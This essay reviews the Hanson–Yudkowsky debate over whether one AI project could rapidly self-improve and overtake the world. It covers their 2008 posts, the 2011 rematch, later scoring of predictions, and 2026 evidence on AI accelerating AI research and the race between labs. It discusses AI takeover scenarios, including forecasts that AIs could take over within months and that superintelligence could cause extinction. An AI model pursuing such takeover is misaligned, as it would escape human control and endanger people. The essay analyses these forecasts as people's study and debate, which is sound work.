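Yudkowsky put off the argument Hanson wanted because he thought it wise to check first whether they disagreed about the past, which might be easier to resolve. In "The First World Takeover", on 19 November, he described how the first molecule to copy itself ended billions of years in which nothing could build on earlier successes. Hanson couldn't imagine that Yudkowsky expected him to dispute anything important there, and his one correction was that life probably began before Earth did. When Yudkowsky said they might still differ over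 emphasis, Hanson replied that twenty-one years of marriage had taught him not to pick fights about that.

Hanson summarized the opposing case himself in "AI Go Foom", explaining that his request "didn't prod a response". The LessWrong rerun page *AI Go Foom* dates his summary 19 November, one day after the request. Yudkowsky commented that he was rushed and would rather answer in posts. He wrote about twenty over the next three weeks, so in practice he took up the burden of arguing his case, whether or not he agreed that it was his.

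### Where they stood at the end

In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, Hanson named locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the rest, as the main point of dispute, and he reduced it to a question about AI design. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and developers share it, the whole industry may grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. He argued that one project could do so only if there were many powerful architectural insights, each leading quickly to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He later guessed sixty doublings. He saw no sign of such a sequence in AI research, and asked what Yudkowsky knew that nobody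 else did.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in "True Sources of Disagreement". It bothered him that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less. He wanted to look inside the boxes and consider what would happen if the brain were enlarged, sped up or redesigned. He wrote that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a century, and that four chimpanzees don't equal one human. He also suspected that the demand for tested abstractions wasn't Hanson's real reason for disagreeing.

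Hanson was puzzled, since people usually complain that economists assume too little humanity. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or people. But every model omits something, and Hanson's could treat better mental parts as products that AIs buy and sell. How easily anyone could improve those parts was "exactly the debate we've been having". That looks to me like the crux, and neither man's method could settle the question without evidence about minds.

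Hanson and Yudkowsky had less success restating each other's views. Hanson contrasted his "dry account" of slowly accumulating innovations with a saga in which a few geniuses build a God. Yudkowsky said that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". Hanson wrote in "What Core Argument?" on 10 December that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but "there's just not much there". The next day, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them in "What I Think, If Not Why". More than half of the list dealt with how to give an AI good values, which Hanson's estimate didn't depend on.

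Neither man announced a new estimate in these closing posts. In 2011, Hanson still called the scenario possible but "not very likely." Much later, Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1%. That estimate is for a different event, since an AI could take over without destroying anything, but there is no sign that Hanson had changed his mind.

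### Why they thought they should agree

Both men believed that honest reasoners shouldn't disagree like this. Yudkowsky had described them on 20 November as people who both "know that disagreement is not allowed". The idea comes from a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly, even on different evidence. If their resulting probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, so that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the numbers must be equal.

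To prove this, let E be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person would give the claim the same probability, *p*, whatever private evidence they had that was consistent with E, so the claim's probability given E alone must also be *p*. By the same reasoning, it must be *q*, the second person's probability. They have the same prior, so the claim can have only one probability given E, and *p* = *q*.

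Yudkowsky explored how this breaks down in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", using the example of a fair coin that has already landed. You say your evidence makes heads 80% likely, or 4:1. Someone with independent evidence hears this and puts heads at 25%, or 1:3. If they trusted you completely, their own evidence must favour tails by twelve to one, and you should now say 25% too. But if they thought you overconfident and counted your evidence as only 2:1, theirs favours tails by only six to one. If you think the discount was unfair, you should combine 4:1 with 1:6 and say 40%. (The book has 57%, which doesn't follow from these numbers.) You now disagree about how much to trust each other, and Yudkowsky thought that arguments about this trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

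He listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person clearly has flawed arguments, hasn't taken in yours, or trusts themselves too much. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists.

The theorem doesn't show that either man argued in bad faith. Neither was a perfect reasoner, and Hanson's ceiling and floor didn't give them common knowledge of two exact probabilities.

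### The rematch and some later disagreements

When they debated again at Jane Street in June 2011, they spent less time on method and more on the evidence about minds. Yudkowsky argued that powerful architectural insights remained undiscovered, citing among other evidence the common IQ factor in human abilities. Hanson answered that people with high and low IQs needn't have different brain architectures. He also pointed out that Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired, had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of content.

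The audience's narrow swing to Hanson settles very little. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, so Hanson won only by losing fewer. A commenter on Hanson's account of the debate pointed out that the margin had changed by less than the twenty votes the two sides lost. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific" and said that more people were now undecided.

Later organizers tried harder to produce agreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially put the chance at 5% and the median expert at 25%. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting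 each other's answers, the superforecasters fell to 2.5% and the experts stayed at 25%. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarize the other side to its satisfaction, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to do. Their forecasts didn't converge either. The article's author, a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes that the arguments are too weak to change beliefs formed over a lifetime, which fits the 2008 debate fairly well.

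Some disagreements have become easier to test, though. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who agreed on more than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, and Erdil around 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. They traced most of the gap to whether better AI software could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed supply of computing power. Their forecasts can be checked at the start of 2029, although this explosion wouldn't require one AI to overtake the rest, as the one Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed would. If the estimates were exactly 50% and 20%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to one, and no explosion would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to one.

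## What later AI development says about the points in dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky's smaller disagreements are easier to check than their largest one. Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI, and he was wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while software companies now build their products with AI. But "hand-coded" doesn't describe that AI very well, because programmers write a learning procedure rather than the knowledge itself, then use that procedure to train a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing. The network learns to imitate that writing, so it owes more to human minds than the post's hand-coded AI would, though far less than a brain emulation would.

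Hanson did worse on timing. In 2008 he accepted that hand-coded AI was many decades off, and in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. He said that if AI could appear in a single jump at any moment, an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance each year, which is high enough to worry about. But he thought progress came mostly in small steps, so a field that had taken seventy years to get halfway was very unlikely to finish in the next five. He added that he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who said "We're almost there."

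Seven years later, such people are easy to find. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose arguments Hanson was criticizing in 2019, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Tabarrok (2026) quoted Scott Aaronson in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* as thinking the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher. Even if Christiano is wrong by ten years, a century looks much too long. Yudkowsky comes out better partly because he had claimed less during the debate, when his position was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

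### Scoring the predictions in 2023

In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong went through the whole debate, including the 2011 rematch and Yudkowsky's 2013 report, for predictions that events had already tested. The reviewer asked whether a follower of Hanson or of Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. This test is sensible for two people who seldom gave numbers, but it depends on how one interprets each prediction, and commenters disputed several of the reviewer's interpretations.

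Later development favored Yudkowsky on emulation, but only slightly, because both men had been very unsure. It favored him more clearly on Cyc, Lenat's project after Eurisko, which was a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired Cyc in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc could do only some counting and simple logic. Modern language models work without Cyc's database.

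The reviewer sided with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson argued in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". This fairly describes AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. It ran on graphics chips, which allowed it to be much larger than earlier networks. The computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

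Some commenters objected that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Others thought that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress on their own hardware if someone had given them the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Yudkowsky's guess about what is possible on a desktop may still be right. But he also expected algorithms to matter more than hardware in practice, and researchers didn't find the algorithms until they had the hardware to try them on. He has since attributed this to the limits of the researchers, not to any basic fact about computing.

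Sharing between AIs matters more for the largest disagreement, because it affects whether one project can pull ahead. The reviewer thought Hanson had clearly won here too. As he predicted, designs had converged, first on neural networks and then mostly on the transformer, so an improvement made for language can often help with images or speech. Developers also reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

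One commenter would have given this point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one, which is surprising on Hanson's view. Another noted that averaging requires networks that shared the early part of their training. If one model has learned fact X and a separate model has learned fact Y, there is no easy way to give each model the other's fact. A third answered that most models are trained on much the same text, so there is little to gain from combining them.

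Yudkowsky seems to have been largely right that AIs can't simply transfer their concepts to one another. But he was wrong to infer that one AI's gains would therefore stay with it. A rival can read about the method, or train its own model on text the better model has produced, even if the two systems represent concepts differently. Hobbyists were already doing the latter with GPT-4 in 2023.

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall, and took this as support for Hanson's policy of relying on tested abstractions. The sample was small, though, and giving Cyc more weight could make it a draw. One commenter thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson. When Hanson called architecture overrated, he was agreeing with Lenat that people needed to code knowledge by hand, which suggests that he shouldn't have expected deep learning to work at all. His remark about old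 methods and cheap hardware fits deep learning well, but his praise of Cyc fits it badly, so the judgment of Hanson depends heavily on which a reader treats as his real view. Another commenter who had revisited the debate thought Yudkowsky came off better, and that he had made a few major mistakes but his arguments could be repaired.

### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

The reviewer left open how much an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. Yudkowsky thought he had good evidence on this in October 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues noted in *The Problem* (2025) that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

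In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky wrote that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He thought Hanson was relying on the need for such knowledge to prevent rapid gains. If Hanson's side now wanted to say that the real world is much harder to learn than Go, Yudkowsky thought they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was very little evidence against his view, which had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content.

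That was a reasonable reply, and the next few years mostly supported it. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, had to start from records of human play. (The reviewer also cited OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that one learned by playing against itself.) Language models, the most general systems, then turned out to need a large fraction of everything people have written. Developers now add a lot of training by trial and error, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but they still start with human text.

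Yudkowsky also claimed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as evidence for his side. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training in many fields, with little carrying over between them, and so hadn't thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. He recalled arguing that people can design cars even though they have no cortex for it, as they do for vision. The reviewer searched the debate book for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI good enough to replace a human in one demanding job, such as biology research, could learn many others. That prediction is about the breadth of the AI's abilities and doesn't settle whether the AI would be simple.

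Still, his description of Hanson was fairly accurate. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the key to intelligence is many tools that aren't fully general. A single network that can write code, translate and answer legal questions is evidence against that view, regardless of who predicted it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one AI would overtake the rest. Yudkowsky expected this because he thought AI would accelerate its own improvement, and there is now some direct evidence of acceleration. Staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as progress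 between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would do better with AI researchers and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

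A doubled pace doesn't show that AI has passed Yudkowsky's threshold, since the self-improving compiler in his example also got faster before it stopped improving. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and it's uncertain how well this carries over to messier work.

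The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people conflate several things. Handing a task to an AI doesn't automate the whole process around it, and automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion. He cites software, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and where it is unclear how much better off users are. He expects AI to take over whatever tasks people understand well enough to specify. Humans would keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify, and that would limit the speed of the whole process. This is a concrete version of Hanson's "muting effects". It is plausible for companies as they are now, but it assumes that AIs won't learn to do the work in between, and much of what Lifland and colleagues forecast is that they will.

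AI might progress rapidly while the rest of the world changes slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect this. She proposes measuring a takeoff by how much physical technologies such as batteries and robots improve in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. This is closer to what Hanson was forecasting in 2008, the growth of the whole economy, which is nowhere near doubling every month.

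### Whether anyone is pulling away

So far the leading companies have stayed close together. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi's weights by 4 November, which would let anyone with enough hardware run it. This looks much more like the world Hanson described, with leaks and shared standards, than like one project getting far ahead of all the others.

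This is limited evidence, because the index covers only models that companies have announced, and they may have better ones in private. METR's staff looked at data on unreleased models at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its secrets are valuable and that publishing them would help its rivals catch up, which gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky.

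The other reason is that a short lag can become a large lead. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, those six months amount to five years of work at the old pace. Yudkowsky made the same point about fast minds in 2008. Whether the leader could use its advantage before the follower caught up would depend partly on theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

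*Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) describes a few organizations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, that each run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. If one of these companies did overtake the world, it wouldn't quite be the event in Hanson's post. Its AI wouldn't start out "nearly powerless", and after a year of public forecasts nobody could say it had come without warning. It would also be hard to say whether thousands of agents, many of them copies of one model, were a single AI. Hanson's estimate of less than 1% could therefore still be correct as worded. But the broader motion he opposed in 2011 was only about how much the first movers would control, so a giant laboratory overtaking everyone would settle that motion in Yudkowsky's favour.

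Some people still defend the original scenario of a small project, including Steven Byrnes, who studies what brains can teach researchers about AI safety. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he expects language models to fall short of superintelligence because they depend so heavily on imitating people. He argues that a different kind of AI, which learned more like the brain, might need far less computing power, since the brain already learns that efficiently. He thinks a small team could take such an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

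If Byrnes is right, the close race between today's companies is weak evidence about the takeoff, because they are building a different kind of AI from the one that would take off. In his scenario, there is little visible progress before the jump, which makes it hard to test in advance. But it also requires language models to stall before they reach superintelligence, and METR's findings make that somewhat less likely. The models might also find the better approach themselves, in which case the jump would begin inside a large company after all.

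### What the two men have said since

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would especially influence him. He thought most innovation was smoother than people imagine. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose in many small steps and only a few larger ones. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lumpy innovation, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

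The transformer may be the best candidate for the kind of discovery Yudkowsky's scenario requires. It is a fairly simple idea that improved AI in many fields at once. But Google's researchers had published it in 2017, before Hanson spoke, and its full value appeared only over several years, as developers built larger networks and refined them. How much those networks owed to big ideas is still in dispute. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, while a commenter on the 2023 review expected that two insights at most would explain the difference. Everyone could use the transformer, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires a discovery that one project makes and keeps to itself long enough to pull ahead. No such discovery has come to light.

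Hanson was still arguing against Yudkowsky in 2023. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of appearances, includes a podcast from that April called "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong", followed by recorded discussions of AI risk with several other people, including James Miller.

Yudkowsky has become more definite about timing. In August 2025, he, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expected AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Neither prediction requires one project to pull far ahead of the others. In their view, the outcome would be just as bad if several companies reached superintelligence together, so Yudkowsky's warning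 now depends much less on the event to which Hanson gave less than a 1% chance.
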